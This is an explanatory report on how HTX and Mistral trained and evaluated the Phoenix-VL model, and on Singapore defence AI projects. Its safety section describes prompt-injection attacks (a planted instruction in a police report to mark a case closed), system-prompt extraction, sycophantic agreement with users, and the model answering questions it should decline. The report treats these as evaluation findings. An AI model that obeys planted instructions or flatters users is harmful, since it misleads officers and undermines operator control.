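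Replay has limits. *When to Review* (2026) notes that a model retains some examples after one repetition but quickly forgets others, so uniform replay wastes effort on the examples it retains and can miss those it forgets. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that a model can forget many individual examples while its overall accuracy stays the same, so average scores may not reveal the loss. Its own experiments suggest a further limit, because replay during continued pretraining did not make up for leaving specialist data out of the original pretraining. HTX could not add Singapore's laws to Mistral's original pretraining data.

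The team also used model merging, which averages the parameters of several saved copies of a model. Averaging cancels some of the random error that each copy carries from the last batches of text it processed. The team tried different combinations of the last few copies and chose one based on test results.

These precautions mostly worked. By the end of instruction tuning, Phoenix translated between English and Tamil much better than Mistral Medium 3.1 but had become worse at math problems that involve pictures. Ray and colleagues think the instruction data probably caused that drop.

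### Making room for long documents

During continued pretraining, the model processed at most 4,096 tokens at a time, or roughly 3,000 words of English. This saved computing time because, in the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. But an investigator may want to give the model a file of several hundred pages. In the second stage, the team used 250 billion tokens to extend the limit to 131,072 tokens, 32 times the earlier length.

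Training the model on longer texts is not enough by itself. A model of this type represents each token's position by rotating lists of numbers, and it uses the difference in rotation between two tokens to determine how far apart they are. Distances far beyond those in its training produce combinations of angles that the training did not cover. The team used a method called YaRN, which slows some of the rotations so that long distances produce angles closer to those in training, while leaving the fast rotations that distinguish neighbouring words mostly unchanged.

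The model divides a fixed total of attention among all the preceding tokens, so with 100,000 of them the relevant sentence may get very little. The team's second adjustment was to rescale the attention scores according to position, which keeps the important ones prominent in a long text.

Long documents made up most of the data, but the team mixed in shorter ones so that the model would not get worse at ordinary questions. The team also began using a larger Mistral model as a teacher, and did so again in the next stage.

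### Instruction tuning with a larger model as teacher

After the first two stages, Phoenix could continue a text but was not yet a reliable assistant. Such a model may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The team then instruction-tuned Phoenix on about 15 billion tokens of conversations, summaries of long documents, and questions about sets of documents. Replay data brought the total to about 16 billion.

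The training error covered only the assistant's side of each conversation. The model still used the user's words as context but was not trained to predict them. Otherwise, part of the training would have gone toward imitating people asking questions.

The team combined two objectives. With cross-entropy, the model learns from the example answer. With distillation, it learns from the probabilities that a stronger model, here Mistral Large 3, gives to every possible next token. Ray and colleagues describe the combination in words. In its usual form, it looks like this:

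L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_KD

L_CE = −log q(y)

L_KD = Σ T(v) · log [T(v) / q(v)]

Here y is the next token in the example answer, q(v) is the probability Phoenix gives to a token v, and T(v) is the probability the teacher gives to it. The sum runs over the vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. L_KD is zero when Phoenix's probabilities match the teacher's and grows as they diverge. The software averages both terms over all the tokens in the answers. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher gets. The team did not publish α's value.

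Suppose an answer begins "The Minister may, by" and continues with "order". Cross-entropy only rewards a higher probability for "order". If the teacher gives 60% to "order", 30% to "notification" and the rest to other words, distillation also teaches Phoenix that "notification" would have been reasonable and "bicycle" would not. Each token therefore carries more information, which helps when good examples are scarce.

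Liu and colleagues found that their small models learned more in pretraining from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the more capable Mistral Medium 3, but benefited from a stronger teacher in the later stages. The later result supports using Mistral Large 3 for instruction tuning, although they tested models with at most 14 billion parameters. A teacher also passes on its errors. If it confuses two Singapore agencies, training on its probabilities makes Phoenix more likely to make the same mistake.

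Thanks to the Apache licence of Mistral Large 3, HTX could use it as a teacher again without Mistral's permission.

### Local captions and generated legal questions

The fourth stage focused on Singapore. It used 22 billion tokens from two collections, one of captioned images and one of text about laws, policies and local knowledge.

Automatic captions tend to be correct but vague. A general-purpose captioning system labels a certain concrete dragon on a housing estate "Playground". Singaporeans know it as the Toa Payoh Dragon Playground, after the district where it stands. An officer trying to work out where a photograph was taken can get the location from that name, but almost nothing from "Playground". Similarly, "Fire Engine" became "Electric Pump Ladder", which identifies the kind of vehicle.

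HTX had local annotators make these corrections. They rewrote or expanded existing captions using what they knew of Singapore, and searched the web when needed. A written playbook set common rules, and a procedure for reaching consensus was meant to catch mistakes and keep names consistent. Ray and colleagues don't report how many annotators took part or how often they disagreed, so it is hard to judge how reliable the captions are.

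The team produced the legal and policy text mostly by machine:

1. It collected documents from verified public databases.
2. It gave them to leading language models, which it does not name, and had them write complex questions and answers based only on those documents.
3. A filter discarded answers that the source did not support. This is called rejection sampling: the models generate more answers than the team needs, and only those that pass the check go into the training data.

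Suppose a permit lasts 12 months according to a document. The filter should reject an answer that gives 24 months or adds a renewal fee that isn't in the document. But it compares an answer only with its source. If another law exempts some applicants, an answer that leaves out the exemption can match the document and still mislead the reader. The filter also can't detect whether Parliament has since changed the law.

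Training had two steps. In all the earlier stages, the team had kept the parameters of the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers, fixed. The encoder divides an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and the model then merges each block of four squares into one token, so an image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels takes up about 1,600 tokens. An adapter converts the results into a form that the language part can use.

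In the first step, the team trained the encoder and the adapter along with the language part, because the model learned local sights better that way in experiments. The data was 30% image-and-caption pairs and 70% text. In the second step, the team froze the encoder and the adapter again to protect what they had learned, and trained only the language part on the remaining text. Both steps included replay.

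The stage raised Phoenix's scores on HTX's four Singapore tests by three to ten percentage points. Ray and colleagues note that the model was strong on these tests beforehand, and they attribute this strength to continued pretraining.

### Training on preferences and degrees of confidence

In the last stage, the team used people's preferences between acceptable answers to make Phoenix more helpful and its style more consistent. The team also wanted to stop the model from repeating itself endlessly, as earlier versions sometimes did.

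Human annotators ranked answers for clarity, brevity, how well they followed instructions and several other qualities. The team then trained Phoenix with Online Direct Preference Optimization (ODPO). For each prompt, Phoenix generated two answers, a separate reward model estimated the probability that the first was better, and the training software adjusted Phoenix accordingly. "Online" means that the current version of Phoenix generates the answers, so training corrects its current mistakes rather than those of an older version.

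The calculation starts from a margin m, which measures how far training has shifted Phoenix towards answer A and away from answer B:

m = β · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

π(A) is the probability that Phoenix now gives to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability under a fixed reference copy, and β is a constant. If training starts from the reference copy, m is zero at first. In the ordinary online version, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out, a judge simply names a winner. If A wins, the loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. Training keeps trying to increase m, however close the contest was.

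For Phoenix, the team used the reward model's probability p that A is better. Written out, the loss is:

L = −p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) uses a loss of the same form to train reward models themselves. The slope of the loss is σ(m) − p, so training pushes m up with strength p − σ(m) until σ(m) equals p.

Ray and colleagues mention 55% as an example of a reward model that is only slightly confident. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements from Phoenix:

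| Judgement that A is better | Push towards A at m = 0 | Margin where the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 2.94 |
| A simply named the winner | 0.50 | Never |

At the start, the 95% judgement pushes nine times as hard as the 55% one. If the labels recorded only the winner, both would push with a strength of 0.50, and a near-tie would count as much as a clear result. If training has moved the margin to 1, σ(m) is about 0.73. That is above the target for the 55% pair, so the loss pulls its margin back with a strength of 0.18, but below the target for the 95% pair, so the loss keeps pushing its margin up with a strength of 0.22.

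This helps only if the probabilities are realistic. If a reward model assigns 95% probability to its choices but is right 60% of the time, it will strongly train Phoenix to prefer the worse answer in many pairs. Liu and colleagues, whose method the Phoenix team cites, adjusted their reward model to make its probabilities more realistic. They also automatically counted any answer stuck in a loop as the loser.

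For answers that people had already ranked, the Phoenix team used a fixed allowance for human error, which amounts to setting p slightly below 1 for every winner. The team stopped the stage early, once test results had levelled off. By then, endless answers were down to 3.8%.

### What HTX and Mistral each contributed

HTX paid for the work, supplied most of the listed core contributors and ran the training on its own GPU clusters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the machines have to store each parameter, its planned adjustment and running averages of its past adjustments. For 123 billion parameters that is almost 2,000 gigabytes, far more than one GPU can hold, so the team split all of this data across the GPUs in the cluster.

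HTX unveiled its main computing system, NGINE, on 26 August 2025 at a classified location (Chew, 2025, *The NGINE behind HTX’s AI ambitions*). The first Phoenix already existed by then, so HTX may have trained it elsewhere. Both generations of Phoenix now run on NGINE, and the Home Team's data stays under HTX's control there during training and use (Giam, 2026, *Why sovereign AI is key to scaling public safety impact*). HTX still uses commercial clouds for less sensitive work.

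Mistral supplied the base model, research scientists who worked with HTX's staff, and Forge, its platform for training models on private data. Five of the eight Mistral employees among Phoenix's core contributors also worked on *Ministral 3*, and some of them may have helped develop the preference method. Microsoft was to provide the technology platform under the 2025 contract, but no core contributor to the larger Phoenix model is listed under Microsoft.

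Mistral AI says that HTX "retains control of the models, the infrastructure, and the knowledge". This is largely true of the finished Phoenix, subject to the terms of the private licence. HTX also has the captions, the legal questions and the annotation playbook, and could use them to train another company's model. To do so, it would need a new source of replay data, and its engineers would have to find out for themselves what that model had already learned.

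## How Phoenix performs, and what it takes to run

The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* compares Phoenix with other open-weight models on local knowledge and general ability. It also gives safety test results and the model's measured speed on HTX's machines.

### Knowledge of Singapore

The team that built Phoenix also wrote four tests of local knowledge. One covers the policies and functions of all 16 government ministries, another covers Singapore's statutes, and a third covers the terms and procedures of the Home Team agencies. The fourth consists of questions about pictures of local scenes, landmarks and infrastructure.

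Each model had one attempt at each question, "zero-shot", which means without worked examples in the prompt. None could search the web. The scores are out of 1:

| Test | Phoenix before Singapore-specific training | Final Phoenix | Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government policy | 0.8366 | 0.9265 | 0.8006 | 0.7971 | 0.7225 |
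| Law | 0.7667 | 0.8640 | 0.6144 | 0.5919 | 0.5054 |
| Home Team | 0.8495 | 0.9081 | 0.8691 | 0.8891 | 0.7666 |
| Local pictures | 0.7207 | 0.7509 | 0.6431 | Text only | 0.6716 |

Phoenix's advantage is largest in law, where it gets about 14% of questions wrong, compared with 39% for Qwen 3.5. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Phoenix, but does worse on every test, so size alone does not give a model this knowledge.

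Phoenix's results on questions about the Home Team are less impressive. It leads Nemotron by less than two points overall, and Nemotron does slightly better on the police (0.9152 against 0.9104) and clearly better on the prison service (0.9005 against 0.8733). Two Qwen models also beat Phoenix on prisons. Nvidia presumably did nothing special to teach Nemotron about Singapore's prisons, which means much of what this test covers must be on the public web. The test may be a poor measure of how well Phoenix understands the internal jargon that HTX wanted it to learn.

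The table's first two columns are meant to isolate the effect of the Singapore-specific training. The gains are largest in law and policy. But the "after" scores match the finished model's to four decimal places, even though the finished model had also gone through preference training. The team probably used the finished model's scores in both places, in which case the gains include any effect of preference training.

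Phoenix was already 15 points ahead of Qwen 3.5 in law before this stage, probably because of continued pretraining. But Ray and colleagues do not report how the original Mistral Medium 3.1 scores on the Singapore tests, so it is unclear how much of the tested material that model had already learned.

### What the Singapore scores leave open

These results are good evidence that HTX and Mistral got a lot of local knowledge into the model's parameters, but weaker evidence that an agency needs to train its own model to get good answers about Singapore.

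The team that wrote the tests also chose the training data. It built the law test from statutes and trained Phoenix on legislation and machine-generated legal questions. It searched its pretraining data for copied test questions but describes no such check for the generated questions. Phoenix was meant to learn the statutes, but a test by outsiders would better show whether it can apply them to unfamiliar questions. The team also does not say how many questions each test has, so readers cannot judge whether a lead of one or two points could be due to chance.

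The choice of rivals matters more. None received the Singapore training, which is reasonable for off-the-shelf models, but none received a search tool either. Even on an air-gapped network, an agency could give Qwen 3.5 a local search tool. Search should help most in law, where Qwen does worst, because the answer is usually written down somewhere. Phoenix would improve with search too, and might stay ahead. Until somebody tests the models with search, the 25-point lead in law applies only to models answering from memory.

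The Singapore comparison also leaves out closed models. HTX built Phoenix partly to rely on them less, so it would be useful to know how much local knowledge an officer gains or loses by switching to Phoenix.

### Languages, science and mathematics

Phoenix does well in Singapore's languages. The team used Belebele, a public reading test with 900 multiple-choice questions in each language, along with standard tests of other skills:

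| Test | Phoenix | Qwen 3.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in Malay | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.908 |
| Reading in Tamil | 0.845 | 0.828 | 0.839 |
| Reading in Chinese | 0.933 | 0.935 | 0.921 |
| College-level questions with images (MMMU) | 0.608 | 0.612 | 0.430 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.765 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | 0.502 | 0.652 | 0.329 |
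| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 0.591 | 0.866 | 0.698 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 0.500 | 0.956 | 0.673 |

Phoenix scores highest in Malay and Tamil, but only narrowly. Its lead over Llama in Tamil is about five questions out of 900. Nemotron is much further behind, scoring 0.699 in Tamil, so an agency that chose it for its knowledge of the police would get much weaker results in one of Singapore's official languages.

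On the science and mathematics tests, Phoenix came last of the five models with published scores. After preference training, it scored only 0.325 on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Ray and colleagues say that rivals such as Qwen 3.5 are optimised for mathematics and coding. Qwen 3.5 can also write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The team does not say whether this feature was on, but its score of 0.956 suggests that it was. If so, part of the gap comes from Phoenix answering more directly, which also saves time and computing.

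Qwen 3.5 scores 11 to 15 points higher than Phoenix at following instructions and reading photographed forms, abilities that police officers need more than competition mathematics. The published scores do not support Giam's claim on HTX's website that Phoenix solves complex general problems at a level comparable to leading global systems.

### Whether Phoenix lost any of its original abilities

The team claims that it added local knowledge with "minimal degradation" of the model's broader abilities. A comparison with Qwen cannot test this, because Phoenix did not start from Qwen. The relevant comparison is with Mistral Medium 3.1, and an appendix to the technical report has one, but for an intermediate version of Phoenix:

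| Ability | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Phoenix after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| General knowledge in Indonesian | 0.811 | 0.825 |
| Writing code, five attempts per problem | 0.429 | 0.448 |
| English-to-Tamil translation (BLEU) | 27.7 | 36.8 |
| Following precise writing constraints (Collie) | 0.458 | 0.422 |
| Mathematics with pictures (MathVista) | 0.738 | 0.661 |

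(BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

Up to this point, the claim holds up fairly well. Most scores rose, and the only large drop was in mathematics with pictures. But two more stages followed, totalling 27 billion tokens, and the team gives almost no results for the finished model that are comparable with Medium 3.1's. The exception is Collie, where preference training raised the score to 0.475, above the original.

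The technical report's MMLU scores for the intermediate and finished versions of Phoenix, 0.864 and 0.835, are not comparable, because the intermediate version had five worked examples in its prompt and the finished one had none. The appendix also has no base-model scores for GPQA Diamond or AIME, where the finished Phoenix is weakest, so it is unclear whether Medium 3.1 was just as weak there or Phoenix got worse. Running Medium 3.1 through the final set of tests would show whether Phoenix declined.

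### Safety tests

HTX and Mistral also worked on safety benchmarks for Singapore, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore’s Home Team Science and Technology Agency and Mistral AI partner*. The tests cover several kinds of failure, from misquoting a law to following an attacker's instructions. A larger language model graded many of the answers, so the results depend partly on how reliable its grading was.

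**Reciting the law.** Phoenix's score of 0.619 for reciting statutes comes from the "legislative grounding" test. Ray and colleagues describe it as significantly better than the scores of comparable open-weight models. The score combines precision P, the share of the distinct words in the model's answer that also appear in the statute, with recall R, the share of the statute's distinct words that appear in the answer:

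F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This is a lenient measure. Suppose a law reads "A person must not enter the area without a permit", and the model leaves out "not". All eight distinct words in its answer are in the law, so P is 1. The law has nine distinct words, so R is 8/9 and F1 is 0.94, although the answer states the opposite of the law. The measure also ignores word order. The team has a stricter measure, based on how many words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. It uses that one for further training and published only the word-overlap score.

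**Admitting ignorance.** Some questions have no answer that an air-gapped model could know, such as a current price, a private record or a future event. The team mixed these with answerable questions and calculated two scores:

Prudence = correct refusals / questions the model should refuse

Honesty = (prudence + 1 − false refusal rate) / 2

The false refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that the model declines. Phoenix scored 0.736 for prudence and 0.869 for honesty. With that prudence score, honesty would be only 0.868 even if there were no false refusals, so the two published figures are slightly inconsistent. The false refusal rate must still be close to zero.

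Phoenix therefore almost never declines a question it could answer, but it answers about 26% of the questions it should decline. Ray and colleagues say that in the settings they have in mind, making up an answer is strictly worse than refusing. By that standard, Phoenix answers too often, and the honesty score overrates it by weighting both kinds of error equally. Giam's claim that Phoenix says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure is too strong.

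Two further tests measure sycophancy, the tendency to give in to the user. In one, the user presses the model to accept a factual error. In the other, the user describes a fantastical belief, which the model should not encourage. Phoenix failed 28.5% of the time on average. The team presents this as a good result, but an officer who pushes a mistaken theory of a case could often get Phoenix to agree.

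Phoenix refused 97.6% of harmful requests about images. Some were direct, and others came with a claim of official authority, an emotional appeal, a realistic local scenario or an academic excuse. The team published no matching figure for how often Phoenix wrongly refused legitimate requests. A model that refused everything would score 100%, and police work involves many legitimate questions about weapons, drugs and injuries.

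**Hidden instructions.** In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants text meant to override the operator's instructions. A scammer might file a police report containing an instruction to mark the case as closed. Such attacks succeeded against Phoenix 6% of the time, and attempts to make it reveal its operator's instructions succeeded 8% of the time. Attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. The people who connect Phoenix to other systems therefore need to limit what it can do without approval.

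### Memory, speed and electricity

Phoenix's 123 billion parameters take up 246 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia B200, the GPU that HTX used for its speed tests, has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least two. Storing each parameter in one byte would let the model fit on one GPU, with little room to spare and possibly some loss of accuracy, but HTX published no results for that setup.

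The GPUs also need memory for every conversation in progress, because the software saves intermediate results for each token to avoid calculating them again. Each of Phoenix's attention layers has 96 parallel units, called heads, and each group of 12 heads shares one set of saved results. This reduces the memory needed for those results to a twelfth of what it would be if each head had its own set.

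To generate each token, the GPUs have to read all the parameters from memory. They can read them once and calculate the next token for many users' conversations together. Adding users therefore raises the total output, although each user's answer appears more slowly.

HTX measured this trade-off with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. It counted 2.17 kilowatts of power for each GPU, including its share of the rest of the system. With four GPUs and 64 simultaneous users, each user received 45 tokens a second:

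64 × 45 = 2,880 tokens per second

4 × 2.17 kW = 8.68 kW = 0.00868 MW

2,880 / 0.00868 ≈ 332,000 tokens per second per megawatt

This agrees with the published figure of about 330,000. The same calculation for the other settings also comes close to HTX's figures, which are almost 660,000 for two GPUs and under 50,000 for eight:

| GPUs | Users | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per megawatt | Time for a 1,000-token answer |
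|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 22 | 2,816 | 649,000 | 45 seconds |
| 4 | 64 | 45 | 2,880 | 332,000 | 22 seconds |
| 8 | 8 | 90 | 720 | 41,000 | 11 seconds |

Two GPUs produce almost as much text in total as four. With four, HTX pays for twice the hardware and electricity so that each user waits half as long. It chose four GPUs because it wants chatbot users to get at least 40 tokens a second, and it plans to start another copy of Phoenix whenever more than 64 people are using one. Pairs of GPUs would be better for work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarising a backlog of reports overnight.

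Ray and colleagues blame the poor efficiency of eight GPUs on the time the chips spend exchanging results and on current software. Only eight people shared the machines in that test, which must also account for some of the inefficiency.

Each answer uses little electricity. At the four-GPU setting, 1,000 tokens take about 0.8 watt-hours, roughly what a 10-watt light bulb uses in five minutes. The GPUs are the larger commitment. The test covers only short requests, and a long investigation file would use far more memory, leaving room for fewer users. HTX published no speeds for documents of that length.

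Qwen 3.5 is almost the same size as Phoenix but uses only 10 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs about a twelfth of the arithmetic. That should make it cheaper to run, though HTX did not publish Qwen's speed on the same machines. An agency that chooses Phoenix for its local knowledge probably pays more for each answer.

### Use by the Home Team

HTX has put Phoenix into service, but public evidence suggests fairly light use in the first weeks. Giam reported on 8 June 2026 that Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium had processed "millions of tokens" through Teammate, the Home Team's internal chatbot, since late April. HTX's developers had also connected their own software to the model and sent it thousands of requests.

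Millions of tokens is not much for a language model. At full load, one four-GPU copy of Phoenix generates 10.4 million tokens an hour. HTX's speed test used 2,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, if officers had used five million tokens in about six weeks, they would have had 2,500 exchanges, or 60 a day across the whole Home Team. A hundred million tokens would be about 1,200 exchanges a day. HTX has not published how many people use Phoenix or how often they accept its answers.

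Teammate is older than Phoenix-VL. HTX launched it for all Home Team officers on 26 January 2026, according to *HTX launches Home Team AI Suite to boost AI adoption* (Yap, 2026). Officers can use it to search their own files and get answers with citations. Some may therefore be using Phoenix to answer questions from documents they supply, which is a different task from the closed-book tests on which the team reports its best results.

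The most concrete claims about time saved also predate Phoenix-VL. HTX's *How the Home Team AI Suite is powering a smarter public service* quotes an immigration officer who saves up to three hours a day by using Teammate for tasks such as drafting briefings and summarising incident reports. In trials, a related tool for procurement documents cut processing time by up to 30%, with 80% accuracy. HTX describes Teammate's model at that time only as open-source and does not name the procurement tool's model, so these savings cannot be credited to Phoenix-VL.

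Mistral AI says the benefit to officers is "immediate" and mentions summaries of incident reports, social media and sensor data, but gives no figures. In a separate article, Giam reports that HTX has collected more than 300 ideas for using AI across the Home Team and put 10 applications into service, and that it planned to release 30 more later in 2026. One of the 10 is a chatbot that asks people for missing details when they file a police report. HTX has not said how many of the 10 run on Phoenix.

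Yeo Shun Yi, the technical product manager for Phoenix, told Giam that officers should treat its answers as drafts and that people still make the decisions. Phoenix often answers questions it should decline, so officers will need to check those drafts carefully.

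## Work for Singapore's defence ministry

Singapore's defence ministry began working with Mistral before HTX did, but it has published far less about the results. DSO, the ministry's research laboratory, has built a language model with Mistral. Neither has released the model's size, any test scores, or a list of the languages it covers. The public record consists mostly of short official announcements and a customer story on Mistral's website.

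The ministry was already reorganising around AI when its first message to Mistral went to the company's spam folder. In 2022 Singapore created the Digital and Intelligence Service, a fourth armed service alongside the army, navy and air force. In 2023 it set up a joint laboratory with France to develop AI for defence. Ng, then defence minister, listed both steps and two agreements with the United States in *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2025). A French supplier therefore suited the ministry, which was already working with both France and the United States.

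### The agreements and the bodies behind them

Singapore announced the partnership at a defence technology summit in March 2025. According to the announcement, published by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the partners would fine-tune Mistral's existing models and develop a new mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The models were meant to help the Singapore Armed Forces interpret information and plan missions, and had to be able to run on the ministry's own machines without an internet connection.

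Four Singapore bodies took part. MINDEF's armed forces are the eventual users, DSTA handles procurement and engineering, and DSO, with more than 1,800 engineers and scientists, does the research. AI Singapore, the civilian research programme behind the SEA-LION models, joined to help adapt the models to local conditions.

DSTA and Mistral extended their collaboration on 18 June 2026, according to DSTA's *News Releases*. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *DSTA and MISTRAL expand collaboration to develop AI agents* reproduces the text of the announcement. The two will work on AI agents, software in which a model plans a task and carries it out in several steps with digital tools, and will research how to evaluate, monitor and govern them. They will also work on drones that navigate using a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. DSTA contributes operational data,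 military use cases and engineers, while Mistral contributes research and its base models.

DSO has meanwhile started a second project of its own with Mistral, which makes five strands of work in all:

| Work | Singapore partner | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models for mission planning | MINDEF, DSTA, DSO | The aim |
| Multilingual mixture-of-experts model | DSO, with AI Singapore | Built, according to Mistral; no scores |
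| Small reasoning models for unmanned systems | DSO | The aim |
| AI agents | DSTA | A plan for joint research |
| Drone navigation | DSTA | A plan to "explore" it |

Mistral is one of several companies working with DSTA. At the same 2025 summit, DSTA and the air force agreed to test software from the American company Anduril for aircraft and drones that operate together. DSTA also announced a wider partnership with Shield AI on autonomy in February 2026 and work with IBM on quantum computing for mission planning in July. If Mistral dropped out, DSTA would lose a supplier of language models but not its whole autonomy programme.

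### The model that DSO built

DSO had been training language models for years before it worked with Mistral. According to Mistral AI's *Building sovereign defense AI*, it wanted AI that could keep working if a vendor withdrew or a supply chain failed. Chieu Hai Leong, who leads DSO's research on language models, says the laboratory wants to be able to train them from scratch. DSO lacked experience training a mixture-of-experts model at scale.

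The design suits a laboratory with a fixed number of GPUs. Laboratories with secret documents often can't rent extra GPUs for a burst of work. A multilingual model needs many parameters to hold the vocabulary, names and facts of every language, but it needs only some of them to answer a question in Malay. Mistral Small 4, for example, has 119 billion parameters and uses 6 billion at a time, so it needs about a twentieth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. Training also takes less computation, so the same machines can process more text.

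These models are harder to train, however. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little, and the GPUs that hold those few experts slow everything down. Engineers therefore make the router spread tokens more evenly, but if they push too hard, it sends tokens to experts that handle them badly. Finding the right settings takes practice, and Chieu says that published research often lags behind what works. DSO chose Mistral because the company had already trained and deployed such models.

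Mistral AI reports that the finished model had "leading performance in its class" on tests of Southeast Asian languages and was good enough for DSO's operational uses. It doesn't name the tests, the rival models or the standard DSO set. HTX published Phoenix's weak results alongside its strong ones, so outsiders can judge the trade-off. DSO's model may be just as good or better, but a vendor's customer story is weak evidence of that. Chieu's statements in the story are some evidence, since he works for the customer, but they concern what DSO learned, not how the model scored. Language tests are also a poor measure of how well a model helps plan a mission.

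### Forge, and who keeps the result

Mistral AI launched Forge, its system for training customers' own models, on 17 March 2026, a year after the defence partnership became public. The DSO team used an earlier set of Mistral's tools, which the company later built into Forge. Mistral's notice *Mistral AI Launches Forge, a Sovereign AI Solution Born from Singapore Collaboration*, published by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, gives Singapore more credit than the evidence supports. It lists DSO and HTX among six partners but doesn't identify any part of Forge that came from either. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat (*Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*) that Forge packages the methods Mistral uses for its own flagship models, so DSO was more likely an early customer than the source of Forge.

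The most valuable part of Forge is probably its "recipes", which are settings that Mistral has tried on its own models, such as how to mix different kinds of data and how to divide work among GPUs. Mistral AI's *Forge* lists tools for every stage, from generating artificial training examples to running the finished model. Some of them rerun old tests after each change to catch any skill that has got worse, and let engineers go back to an earlier version.

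Forge also offers a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation. Instead of adjusting a large table of parameters W, engineers leave it alone and train two thin tables, A and B, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. This is enough to teach a model a format or a style of answer, but DSO wanted a new multilingual model, which takes full training.

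The customer supplies the data and the staff who know what a good answer looks like. If it trains on its own premises, it also supplies the GPUs, and Mistral charges a licence fee but nothing for computing. Mistral charges extra for preparing data and for placing its scientists with the customer.

Salamanca says Mistral sees none of the data when a customer trains on its own machines. Mistral seems to have had more access in the DSO project, because both teams worked in a shared development environment, with training data that included language content obtained through AI Singapore. A laboratory could sensibly build a general model in a shared environment and then train it further on secret documents by itself. Mistral and DSO have not said whether they divided the work this way.

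DSO's contract is not public, so its rights over the model are uncertain. A defence laboratory would want to avoid some of Mistral AI's standard terms for customers who get its models through cloud companies or resellers. Under these terms, the customer owns its data and the model's answers, but Mistral still owns its models. When the agreement ends, the customer has seven days to destroy every copy of the models, including customised ones. Mistral also watermarks the weights it hands over so it can trace a leak.

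DSO would be in a stronger position if it had trained the model from scratch, since the model would then contain no older Mistral weights. The customer story says that DSO needed models trained from scratch, but not whether this was one of them. Given how much DSO cares about independence, it presumably negotiated the right to keep what it built, and its engineers will keep their experience whatever the contract says.

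### Smaller models for unmanned systems

DSO's second project with Mistral is about small reasoning models that run "at the edge", meaning on the vehicle itself. A drone that relies on a distant data centre can't reach its model when an enemy jams its radio link. The models have to be small because the drone must hold them in memory. A mixture-of-experts model is a poor fit because all its experts have to be in memory at once. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Small 4 would need 119 gigabytes, while a model with three billion parameters would need three.

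A small reasoning model can partly make up for its size by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, but this takes time. If a drone flies at 15 metres a second and its model writes 50 tokens a second, a decision that needs 500 tokens takes 10 seconds, and the drone covers 150 metres. That delay is acceptable for choosing a new route but far too long for dodging a power line, so ordinary control software would still have to fly the aircraft.

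DSTA's navigation research is about how a drone interprets its surroundings. For example, an operator might tell a drone to follow a river to the second bridge and search the east bank. The model has to recognise the river and bridges in the camera image, count the bridges and turn the instruction into a direction of travel. Mistral released Robostral Navigate, a navigation model for robots, the month after it signed with DSTA.

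### How a language model could help plan a mission

To plan a helicopter flight, officers collect orders, weather forecasts, maps, reports of enemy positions and the state of each aircraft. They work out several routes, check them against fuel and airspace limits, choose one and write the orders. If the weather changes, they do much of it again. Gayle Chan, a deputy chief executive of DSTA, said in the 2025 announcement that the work involves vast amounts of data and severe time pressure.

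Software can save a lot of that time. Wong (2026), in *RSAF trials AI-enabled tools that speed up mission planning*, reports that in an air force exercise in Australia, a helicopter planning system cut the work from two hours to 20 minutes. A second tool cut the time needed to coordinate air strikes by up to 80%. The developers, from the air force and DSTA, have not said that either tool uses a Mistral model. They still plan to add machine learning to the helicopter system, so most of its time saving apparently comes from conventional software, and a language model would have to improve on that.

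A language model is most likely to help with text. It can find the relevant paragraph in hundreds of reports, summarise what has changed since yesterday, check a draft plan against the rules and write a first version of the orders. Conventional software should calculate fuel and distance, because a language model writes wrong figures as fluently as right ones.

The most obvious danger is that the model will invent facts. A planner could ask where an enemy radar is and get a confident answer that no report supports. DSO has published no tests, so the closest evidence comes from Phoenix, which answered about 26% of the questions it should have declined. Making the model cite its sources helps, but the planner still won't see any report the model overlooked. An enemy can also plant false reports, or hide instructions to the model in a document it expects Singapore's forces to capture.

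Agents add to the problem because each step builds on the last. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 67% of the time. So DSTA's plan to research monitoring as well as agents is sensible, though DSTA has published no results yet.

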